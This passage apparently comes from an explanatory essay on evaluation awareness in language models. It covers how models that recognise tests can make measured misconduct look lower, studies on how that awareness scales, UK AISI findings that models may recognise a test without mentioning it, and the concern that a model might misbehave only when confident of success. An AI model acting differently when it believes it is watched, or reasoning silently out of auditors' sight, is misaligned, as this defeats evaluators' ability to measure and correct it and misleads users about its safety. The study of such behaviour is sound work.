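Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time in ordinary use but only 2 per cent of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, testers will measure a misconduct rate of 8.4 per cent. If a more capable successor misbehaves at the same two rates but recognises 90 per cent of tests, they will measure 2.8 per cent. Measured misconduct would fall by two-thirds, but users would see no improvement.

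Test results may also exaggerate the danger of ordinary use. Anthropic describes four incidents in which it had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Security exercises involve attacking simulated targets, so a model that believes it is in one may behave worse than it would elsewhere.

It is unclear how fast test awareness grows with capability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it grew steadily with model size across 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, after excluding the Qwen models for anomalous results. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) disputes that any single trend holds within each model family.

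In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 downloadable models to tell test conversations from real ones. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best model scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. Much of this skill came from recognizing a typical benchmark format. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.62.

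Awareness also had no simple effect on conduct. Across 35 of the models, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0 to 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned a grader, but it fell slightly further, to 12.2 per cent, when the prompt described the situation as real. Of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness and its effects, only one was statistically significant. A single "awareness score" would therefore be a poor way to correct a model's test results.

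All of these models are far weaker than the leading ones. UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked. But in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than the earlier Sonnet 4.5 to mention a test without being asked. A model may recognise a test and not mention it, so the distinction between ability and propensity applies here too.

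Alternatively, a sophisticated model might misbehave only when confident of success, a pattern UK AISI says its current methods might not catch. Järviniemi and colleagues found some evidence against this pattern in the models they tested, since whether an action would work had little effect on how often the models took it. They caution that their scenarios conveyed this information rather subtly, so the models may have missed it.

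In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim, Pachocki proposes limits based on pretraining loss. He predicts that as loss falls, the main current methods of auditing alignment will degrade further and models will become more aware of both evaluation and training. He supports the first prediction with OpenAI's finding that a lower loss improves reasoning without a written chain of thought. An auditor who counts written mentions of being tested would miss a model that works this out silently, and so could record less awareness while models were becoming more aware.
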